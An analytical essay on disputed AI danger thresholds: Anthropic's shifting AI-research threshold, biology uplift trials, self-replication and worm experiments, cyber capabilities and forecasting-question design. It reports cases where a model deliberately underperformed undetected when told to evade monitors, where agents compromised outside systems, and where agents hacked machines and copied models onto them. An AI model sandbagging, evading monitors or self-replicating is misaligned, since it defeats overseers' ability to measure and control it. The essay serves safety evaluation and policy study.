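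OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen these protections. It separately paused some training for two weeks because its AI agents had compromised systems at the company Hugging Face during a cyber test. Astra was not involved in that incident.

According to the release documents, when OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. OpenAI reported this behaviour only under such instructions. The behaviour does not affect the Critical finding, because a model cannot fake a working attack. But a low score from a similar model would be weaker evidence that the model is below a threshold.

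### Anthropic's AI research threshold

The third case is the hardest to follow because Anthropic revised the threshold while its models were approaching it. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the lower of two thresholds for AI research. A model crosses it if it can fully automate entry-level research work. Anthropic added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, similar to the one it would have had to produce if the model had crossed the threshold.

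Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. It dropped the threshold for automating entry-level research but kept one for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. The rest of the year's changes appear in the policy's log, accounts of the August risk report, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that compares successive versions of Anthropic's share-offering documents.

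| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| February 24 | The threshold is a model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2 | AI capabilities must improve twice as fast; doubling researchers' productivity is not enough |
| July 8 | Steady or slowing progress does not count, however much AI contributes to it |
| August | AI is speeding up progress, but by less than a factor of 2 |
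| November 2 | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | Claude Mythos 5.2 does not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | The company has met it |

Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, the gain in a year would be 81-fold (9 × 9). To decide that the threshold has been crossed, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling compared with the fastest extended progress it has seen without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research explains a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to still faster progress.

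The August figure was very close to the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public risk report described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

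METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

If an estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.2 and no bias, there is a 44% chance that the true figure is above 2, about nine times the 5% cut-off in the earlier example. Even if the estimate is probably too high, knowing only that it is less than 2 is little help in deciding whether to act. METR's calculation counts as a challenge to the August claim, so the claim is disputed but not overturned.

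Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing US companies make before selling shares to the public, is dated October 26. In the November 10 amendment, which Zinner quotes, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on the demonstrated capabilities of its current models. The amendment also dropped an earlier statement that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

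The November 10 determination concerns the company's expected progress, so it does not contradict the previous day's verdict on Mythos 5.2, which concerns a single model. It also does not overturn the February claim about Opus 4.6, which concerned an older model and a different threshold.

Expectations belong in a warning system because, as Zinner points out, by the time faster progress shows up in test scores, the research behind it has already happened. But if a company can meet a threshold by expecting something to happen, the threshold is partly a forecast, and Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Without a date, even several years of slow progress would not clearly refute the claim.

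Outsiders cannot check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and Zinner notes that this included forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other developers go faster. After reading METR's public report, Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (November 6, 2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

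### Fixed thresholds or overall risk reports

The February rewrite changed much more than the AI research threshold. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the old policy matched each capability level with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, and included a commitment to pause development. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes that commitment as a binary trigger under which Anthropic would stop training a model at a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe.

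The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. The policy keeps thresholds but no longer lists the exact controls each one requires. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a risk report that assesses the models' abilities, the possible threats and the safeguards together.

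Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development. This is a serious argument against one company pausing while others continue, but it does not show that fixed thresholds are a bad way to measure danger, because a company could keep a fixed threshold and drop the promise to pause.

Anthropic argues that thresholds and controls fixed years ahead are often wrong, and its own history supports this. Its first policy, from 2023, would have required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that could copy itself and operate independently at a fairly basic level. A year later, Anthropic decided those abilities did not justify the safeguards and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompted further tests. A binary trigger also treats 1.97 and 2.00 as completely different, although no one can measure AI progress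 that precisely.

A fixed threshold is useful because it commits a developer before it knows how burdensome the commitment will be, and other people can then plan around it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic's rewrite of its policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy's basic design principle is flexibility. Anthropic acknowledges a related weakness, that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

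The checks for changed criteria give mixed results for Anthropic's changes to the AI research threshold. Anthropic made the changes as its models were getting close to the threshold, and the February rewrite removed the threshold that the company was struggling to show its models hadn't crossed. The July revision narrowed the definition again, a week before the date the August report covered. But the new definition still allowed a finding against Anthropic, and four months later the company declared that it had met that definition.

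An overall risk report works better when it contains a threshold others can check. METR could dispute the August report because Anthropic had named a factor of 2 and given figures METR could use to calculate its own. If the report had only called the acceleration moderate, METR could have disagreed but would have had nothing to recalculate. A developer could go further and publish its probability that each threshold has been crossed and the probability at which it would act.

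### Reasons to declare early, late or never

A developer that declares a crossing has to pay for safeguards and may annoy its customers. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. A declaration may also attract regulators, while a competitor that declares nothing avoids these problems. Developers therefore have a reason to delay a declaration, or to define the threshold so vaguely that they never have to decide whether a model has crossed it.

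Anthropic's policy creates a more specific incentive, which is to describe progress in general terms without naming a model and to believe that competitors are close. The policy's strictest commitments apply to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the AI research threshold. Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers such a model. If it has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it must delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The November determination named no model, so FutureSearch did not count it as settling a forecasting question about a formal crossing.

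Developers also have reasons to declare a threshold crossed early. A developer gets credit for caution and advertises how powerful its model is. A company selling shares also has a legal reason, since investors are more likely to sue over a risk it hid than over one it overstated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as a business plan that depends on AI improving AI, and thinks it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. If that reading is right, when the company tells investors that the acceleration threshold has been met, it is both warning them and telling them that its plan is working.

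A declaration is more believable when the developer has to give something up because of it. OpenAI, for example, delayed parts of a major product. On November 10, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of its announcement, although its policy already lists what it plans to do at this threshold, including logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for security threats.

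Outside reviewers can reduce the incentive to stay silent, if the developer lets them publish. Anthropic had the right to veto all of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it made no redactions. METR's November reviews had better terms in one respect, because METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its conclusions depended on that evidence. Without those reviews, the public would have known that Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two, but not that Anthropic had called a figure above two plausible in its private report.

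## How evidence about dangerous capabilities has been revised

Later work has revised the evidence behind these decisions in both directions. Some announcements of danger relied on loose definitions, and some reassuring results no longer hold because models improved or because testers had not brought out the full abilities of the models they had.

### The uplift studies of 2024

In January 2024, two uplift studies concluded that chatbots gave little or no help to people planning a biological attack. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a test of GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Everyone answered questions on five stages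 of creating a biological threat. Experts marked the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for making many comparisons. Running 20 tests at the usual 5% level should produce about one false alarm, so the correction makes each test harder to pass. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant without the correction. Critics objected mainly to this correction, according to Walsh (2024) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

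The critics' objection was reasonable, because the correction reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss, and with biological weapons, missing a real effect is usually the worse mistake. OpenAI made the same point about false negatives. Its study had only 25 people in each subgroup, so it could detect only very large effects.

The other study, by the RAND Corporation, asked 15 teams of three to plan an attack. According to results quoted in the LessWrong post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, teams with one chatbot scored 0.12 points higher on a nine-point scale than teams with only the internet (*p* = 0.87), and teams with a different chatbot scored 0.56 points lower (*p* = 0.25). Walsh objects that RAND studied only planning but announced that chatbots do not increase the risk of an attack.

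RAND had added one team with long experience using chatbots, because other teams were struggling to get past the models' safety features. That team scored nearly twice as high as the comparable teams. Its members were also good at reading scientific papers, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of the chatbot, but it was an early hint that the result depended on who was using the model.

### High test scores and small laboratory effects

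A year later, the evidence looked much more worrying. The Virology Capabilities Test of 2025 asks for practical help with failed laboratory experiments on viruses. BISI's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the experts. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) adds that this held even within the virologists' own specialities. By 2026, an open model roughly matched the experts on this test while doing no better than other open models, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026).

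Zhang and colleagues then tested whether novices could use such abilities. They gave 57 people biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The AI group also beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. However, only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tests, so those results depend heavily on a few individuals.

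The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a similar effect on written work. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise a 20% success rate to 54%, for example, rather than multiplying the rate itself by 4.7.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do biology work in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus and split the work into separate tasks. Participants had no human guidance and had to choose their own materials. On the main measure, completing all three core tasks,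 4 of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%).

| Study | Outcome | With AI, relative to internet only | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy on computer-based problems | 4.16 times | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| AISI | Odds of writing a feasible protocol | 4.7 times | 2.8 to 7.9 |
| Hong and colleagues | Completing all three core laboratory tasks | 0.79 times | 0.24 to 2.62 |
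| Hong and colleagues | Success on a typical laboratory task (statistical model) | 1.42 times | 0.74 to 2.62 |

These results are compatible because the studies compare different things. The virology test compares a model with an expert, while the laboratory trial compares a novice who has a model with one who has the internet and plenty of time.

Suppose a project requires people to work out the right procedure and then carry it out by hand. In a half-hour test, 20% of internet users and 80% of AI users find the procedure, a fourfold difference. Given eight weeks, 80% of internet users and 95% of AI users find it. If only one in ten people in either group has the manual skill to carry it out, 8% of internet users and 9.5% of AI users succeed. The AI is as knowledgeable as the half-hour test suggested, but its users are only about 1.2 times as likely to complete the project.

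Hong and colleagues saw signs of both effects. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching. The models also often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Zhang and colleagues found a related problem on the computer tasks, where models working alone often beat the novices using them. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

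### What a null result leaves open

The laboratory trial left open whether AI makes a difference. The interval for its main measure runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. Only nine of 153 people succeeded, too few to compare the groups well. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

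A trial like this one would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. Studies of that size are possible when nobody has to work in a laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one with 527 teams, about 35 times as many as RAND had.

Other results from the laboratory trial suggest a modest benefit. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (*p* = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was slightly wider and statistically significant. Because the trial had several tasks and two ways of counting participants, one significant result could be luck, but the overall pattern makes a small positive effect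 more likely than none. AISI reports that in its own studies, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Hong and colleagues found no such link for cell culture. Even where the link exists, it may only mean that persistent people both ask more questions and do better work.

The trial also provides evidence about Anthropic's May 2025 ASL-3 decision, because Claude Opus 4 was one of the models participants could use. The results suggest that the help Anthropic could not rule out was small for most novices, though they do not exclude a real effect.

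### Has AI crossed the self-replication red line?

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that AI agents could replicate themselves. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) describes tests of agents built on two freely available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The researchers told each agent to copy itself as a running program on the same machine and did not intervene. The Llama agent succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and the Qwen agent in 9 of 10. OpenAI and Google had reported that their own, stronger models could not replicate themselves.

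The Fudan team counts an AI system as having replicated itself if it creates a separate, working copy without human help during the process. The agents did this, which required them to work out which programs they consisted of, start them in the right way and fix errors, sometimes over more than 30 steps. In a follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the team defended its approach by arguing that earlier evaluations had tested only parts of the process, while its own had tested the whole task.

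But the definition leaves out most of what makes replication dangerous. People worry about an AI that spreads to machines its owners don't control and stays there. In the Fudan trials, the model's files were already on the machine, and the researchers supplied the computing power, gave the order to replicate, and could switch everything off. Their summary reports that the systems could use replication to avoid being shut down, but somebody had added code to that test telling the agent to copy itself when a shutdown signal arrived. The experiment shows that the agents could follow such an instruction, but gives no evidence that they would try to survive without one.

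AISI's RepliBench breaks self-replication into obtaining a model's files, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running, with simplified tasks for each. On 11 of its 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. These two did best at the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, and worst at installing a copy and keeping access. AISI concluded that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

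That assessment is already out of date. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could break into another computer and start a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. The Claude agents copied a Qwen model because Anthropic does not release its own models' files. A Qwen agent copying its own model succeeded in up to 33% of attempts.

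The next month, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) objected that earlier replication tests had not shown an AI spreading by itself through a varied network, and presented a program that spread this way. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results of 15 one-week runs on an isolated network of 33 machines.

| Test | What the system had to do | Result |
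|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues at Fudan, 2024 | Start a copy on the same machine | 50% and 90% of trials |
| AISI, summer 2025 | Do simplified versions of separate steps | Over 60% for the two best models |
| Air and colleagues, May 2026 | Break into a vulnerable machine and start a copy there | 81% for the best model |
| *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, June 2026 | Spread through a vulnerable network for a week | 20.4 of 33 machines on average |

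Both 2026 experiments used machines with known kinds of weakness, and the worm's designers did not try to hide it. A well-defended network would be harder to enter, and its owners would try to remove the copies. Still, AI systems were meeting much stricter definitions of replication within 18 months of the Fudan announcement, so anyone who dismissed the announcement and ignored later evidence would now be badly out of date. The Fudan result holds under its own definition of replication, but the claim that AI had crossed a red line in 2024 remains disputed because it depends on where one draws the line.

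### Claude Mythos Preview and the small models

The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview was about whether its abilities were unusual. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced the model with Project Glasswing, a programme that let selected companies use it to secure important software. *Claude Mythos & Cybersecurity* (2026), a blog post, quotes Anthropic's central claim that Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in "every major operating system and every major web browser" when a user directed it to. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

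Mythos's lead over Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, depends on the measure. According to mythos.one's *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Mythos produced 181 working exploits in a test on the Firefox browser, while Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. That makes Mythos look about 90 times as good. It looks only moderately better on the CyberGym benchmark, where *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports scores of 83.1% for Mythos and 66.6% for Opus 4.6.

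Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much of this ability was already widely available. Fort's company, AISLE, showed several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised to small, cheap models that anyone can download, and the models produced much of the same analysis. Fort concluded that the expertise built into the system around the model matters more than the model itself.

Critics replied that AISLE had done the hardest part of the search itself by giving the models the relevant piece of code, often with hints. Commenters on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* also pointed to the false alarms. The models flagged the flaw in all 18 tests where there was one, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 tests where there was none. If one function in a thousand were flawed, a scan of a thousand functions with those error rates would flag the flawed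 one and about 666 sound ones, and somebody would have to check them all.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* tested the objection by varying how much help the models got. Given a whole file, as in Anthropic's method, none of the models found the flaw. Given only the function that contained it, they came closer, but they found it reliably only after receiving a precise description of how it worked.

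AISLE then responded with a better experiment in *System Over Model*, using a simple program that scans entire codebases without being told where to look. With small models, the program repeatedly detected a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had showcased. AISLE already knew about that flaw when it built the program, but the scans also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. This is good evidence that small models can help find real flaws if the software around them is good enough. Semgrep's result does not contradict this, because Semgrep tested models without that software.

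Finding flaws is only part of Anthropic's claim, however. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* notes that the sceptical reports left open whether Mythos was still better at building working exploits, which the Firefox test measured. AISLE has therefore refuted the idea that only a model like Mythos could find such flaws, but it has not refuted Anthropic's claim about what Mythos could do.

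Evidence from outside Anthropic also supports a real advance. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview and called it "a step up over previous frontier models", in an evaluation partly reprinted in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, shipped 271 additional fixes in April with the model's help, more than 20 times its monthly average. It also reports that the protections in modern browsers and operating systems still stopped other leading models. By September, GPT-6 Astra had broken through a hardened browser's protections too, so that comparison no longer holds, though Mythos may have been the first to do it.

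### How better elicitation changes a safety finding

AISLE's scanner improved what small models could do without changing the models. Other people can do the same with a model that its developer has judged safe, for as long as they have access to it.

AISI found that two weeks of concentrated work on one leading model's prompts and tools raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. If a developer's danger threshold were 50% on such a test, a model that scored 42% in March could exceed it in April without further training. A score eight points below the threshold is therefore weak evidence that the model can't reach it, unless someone has tried hard to raise the score.

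Better tools also reduce the computation each attempt needs. AISI's improved set-up reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the computing budget that the old one needed, so the old budget is now enough for seven attempts. If these are independent and a success is easy to recognise, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.75<sup>7</sup>, or 87%.

On a benchmark of software tasks, AISI found that the advantage of the best outside tools was largest in late 2024 and seemed to shrink afterwards. But testers rarely know how much more a model could do. AISI warns that it may be underestimating models' capabilities, because it often cannot train them further, does not give them the maximum computing time and does not always build special tools. A malicious user of a downloadable model faces fewer limits and can cheaply remove its training to refuse dangerous requests. If a later test finds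 such a model more dangerous than earlier tests did, its developer cannot recall the copies.

Forecasts of when the next model will cross a threshold can also become outdated. AISI's trends report estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling roughly every eight months. In May 2026, AISI reported that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. A threshold four doublings away should take 32 months to reach at the old rate, but 16 months if the doubling time falls to four months.

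A finding that a model is "below the threshold" should therefore include the date, which version the testers used, whether its safeguards were on, what tools and computing time it had, how long specialists spent trying to improve the result, and how close the model came to the threshold. The developer should also say what would trigger a new test, such as a marked improvement in publicly available tools.

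The laboratory trial gives enough detail to state its finding together with the conditions under which it held. In summer 2025, novices with four hours of training in using AI, an equipped laboratory and general-purpose models without safety filters probably gained less than a factor of 2.6 on a typical task. Hong and colleagues warn against treating this as a worst case, and mention specialised biology models that have appeared since. The summary "AI does not help novices in the laboratory" omits these conditions, so a reader can't tell from it whether the finding still applies.

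## Writing and settling forecasting questions about disputed thresholds

Whoever writes a forecasting question has to state the conditions of a claim before anyone knows the result. Several well-known questions about capability thresholds have run into trouble because people could not agree on what would count as crossing the threshold.

### How a judge settles a question

A judge, who may be the question's author, the site's staff or a committee, compares the evidence with the written resolution criteria and settles the question as yes, no, a date or "ambiguous". An ambiguous question is normally void, so nobody gets a score. Otherwise the site scores each forecast, often by its squared error. A forecast of 90% has a squared error of 0.01 if the answer is yes and 0.81 if it is no, so a bad ruling can give a very good forecast a very bad score.

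When people dispute a threshold, forecasters have to predict the judge as well as the machine. Let *p* be the probability that the machine really crosses the threshold, *a* the chance that the judge rules yes if it does, and *b* the chance that the judge rules yes if it does not. The probability of a yes is then

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

If *p* = 60%, *a* = 70% and *b* = 20%, a good forecaster should answer 50%. A reader who took that as the chance of a real crossing would underestimate it by ten percentage points.

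Criteria that accept an announcement as proof make *b* high, while criteria that demand evidence nobody may ever produce make *a* low. A ruling that follows the criteria can also look wrong later. IBM's 2023 claim about simulating a magnet was overturned after twelve days, so a judge who ruled in the first week would probably have said yes.

### Announced qubits and working qubits

In March 2017 Google's John Martinis told a physics meeting that the company hoped to build and test a 49-qubit computer by the end of the year (Chen, 2017). That same month Metaculus opened *When will the first 49+ qubit universal quantum computer be constructed?* (Anthony, 2017). In November IBM announced a 50-qubit prototype that it was still testing, according to Science News' *Quantum computers take a step forward with a 50-qubit prototype* (2017). Intel announced a 49-qubit chip in January 2018, but some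 physicists were sceptical because Intel had not disclosed how well it worked, according to Physics World's *Intel unveils 49-qubit superconducting chip*. Metaculus settled the question as ambiguous on May 31, 2018.

The most likely reason is that there was no evidence that the existing chips worked as computers. The National Academies' *Quantum Computing* (2019) found that by mid-2018 nobody had published gate error rates for any superconducting chip with more than 50 qubits. The largest superconducting machine with a reported rate had 20 qubits.

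The word "universal" was probably a problem too. In the narrow sense, a universal quantum computer can run any quantum circuit. People also use the word for a large machine that corrects its own errors, which the National Academies estimated would need at least 100,000 times as many qubits as the devices of 2018. Depending on the meaning, the answer could have been November 2017 or a date decades away.

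The forecasters' combined estimate was January 30, 2020. They got no score, but they would have done well if the criteria had required a programmable machine with published error rates and the question had stayed open. Google's Sycamore announcement would then have settled it on October 23, 2019, about three months before their estimate.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative (2022) avoided this problem in a question about the size of IBM's quantum computers. It counted only systems that IBM listed under its customer access plans, and it specified that the question would resolve as no if IBM issued a press release about a larger machine that customers could not use. The crowd's final forecast was 1%, and the event did not happen.

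Sometimes people want to forecast the announcement itself. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release, and the answer was no, so nobody had to decide whether GPT-5 was AGI. Even this kind of question should specify who speaks for the company. If someone had asked the same question about GPT-6 Astra, the judge would have had to decide whether Greg Brockman's personal opinion that AGI had arrived counted as a claim by OpenAI.

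Some resolution criteria accept either an announcement or a demonstration. One AGI question on the prediction market site Manifold can resolve through a demonstration, a "confident credible statement by its developers", or a vote by the author and two experts, whichever comes first. Accepting a developer's statement means the question can resolve even if nobody runs the tests, but it also lets a company settle a question about its own product.

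### Tests that nobody has to run

Metaculus has had a question open since January 2020 about the first "weakly general" AI system, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). One system has to pass four tests:

- a Turing test of the kind needed for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest
- Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can interpret
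- the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, at the 75th percentile and from images of the pages
- the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, exploring all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

It also has to be a single system that could, for example, explain its SAT answers, and not four programs joined together.

The Decoder reported the first two forecasts below, and the others come from Metaculus.

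| When forecasters gave the estimate | Median date |
|---|---|
| About a year before The Decoder's report | October 2042 |
| At the time of The Decoder's report | January 2026 |
| Late October 2025 | October 17, 2027 |
| Earlier in 2026 | June 23, 2028 |
| Later in 2026 | September 3, 2027 |

The question was still open after January 2026. Models improved greatly while the median forecast moved from January 2026 to mid-2028, so the delay probably has more to do with the tests than with AI progress.

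People disagree even about how many tests remain. According to Blockchain News, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick counted only the Atari game in February 2026. But the Turing test may remain too, because Metaculus's administrators had interpreted it as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, and Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk. Current models might pass both tests, but a developer has little to gain by spending money on a 1984 video game. The Loebner Prize can't settle the Turing test requirement either. Metaculus settled a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*, as ambiguous, probably because the contest had stopped running.

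When a question requires a system to pass every test, one rejected test is enough for a no. If a judge has an independent 90% chance of accepting the evidence for each of four tests, the chance of a yes is 66%. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes a test by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage in which completing eight of ten tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence. With the same independent 90% chance for each task, the chance of passing at least eight is 93%.

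Anthropic's thresholds raise a similar problem of wording. FutureSearch's question *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination* runs until May 21, 2027. It resolves yes only if Anthropic formally and publicly states that *a model* has crossed one of its next thresholds, or activates equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's November declaration about its AI research threshold named no model, so FutureSearch was right not to count it. But the question remained open even though Anthropic had already said whether it thought it had reached this stage of automated research.

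FutureSearch still puts the chance of a yes at 78%, mainly because Anthropic is due to publish a new risk report around February 2027 that could document the safeguards. It warns that the report could be late, or that Anthropic could describe the safeguards as "policy updates" without announcing their activation. Much of the remaining 22% therefore reflects doubt about when Anthropic will publish and what words it will use, rather than about its models.

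### A bet with a test attached

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) gives the stake as $20,000. Unlike the weakly general question, the bet has a final test in 2029, run under the Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that administers long-term bets. If no machine has passed by the end of that year, Kapor wins.

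*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets much stricter rules than Jones and Bergen's. Each of three judges chats by text for two hours with each of four candidates, one computer and three people. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

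These rules don't specify how many trials the computer must pass in a session, which has at least three. Suppose a machine is so convincing that each judge ranks the four candidates at random and calls the lowest one the machine. It would pass a trial 9 times in 16, or 56% of the time. In a session of three independent trials, it would pass the session 92% of the time if it needed to pass only one trial, 59% if it needed two, and 18% if it needed all three.

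A three-person committee has to fill such gaps. Each side picks one member, and those two choose the third. Kurzweil and Kapor can change the general rules only if the rules prove inconsistent, unfair, impractical or contrary to Turing's intent, which makes it hard for either to change the terms in his own favour. In 2014, organisers of another test declared that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed, but Kurzweil rejected the result even though it favoured his side of the bet.

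In 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85% chance on *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), while Manifold traders gave him 60% on *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* The gap may partly come from having different forecasters, but Manifold's question also depends on whom the foundation announces as the winner, which could happen without a test if one side concedes. A trader on Manifold's *AGI When?* argued that nobody will train an AI to lie well enough to pass, so "by the letter" Kurzweil should lose. Jones and Bergen's results weaken this argument, because GPT-4.5 passed their test with only instructions to play a persona, though it had to keep this up for just five minutes.

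### Clear wording and a wrong forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected this after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Because the question specified both the test and the human team, nobody could argue that the forecasters had been right under a different reading of the threshold.

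The same survey shows why a threshold and its consequences need separate questions. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the virologists by early 2026. AI met that condition, but this doesn't show that the risk rose fivefold. The laboratory trial of summer 2025 suggests that a model's test score is weak evidence of what novices can do with it. The risk also depends on safeguards. In a scenario where half of non-experts could make influenza with AI, the experts put the risk at 1.25%, or 0.4% if AI companies prevented jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders.

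### Rules for drafting

A question should name the baseline and fix its date. Without a date, a question about Sycamore's lead could resolve either way. If the question makes a comparison with people, it should specify who they are and when they do the tasks.

A forecasting question should also name its judge. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* required "industry experts" to agree, and one trader refused to bet because they considered such experts biased. The Kurzweil committee is a better model when no neutral organisation is available. Long-running questions also need a substitute judge in case the original becomes unavailable. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* gives the example of criteria that rely on a media outlet that later closes.

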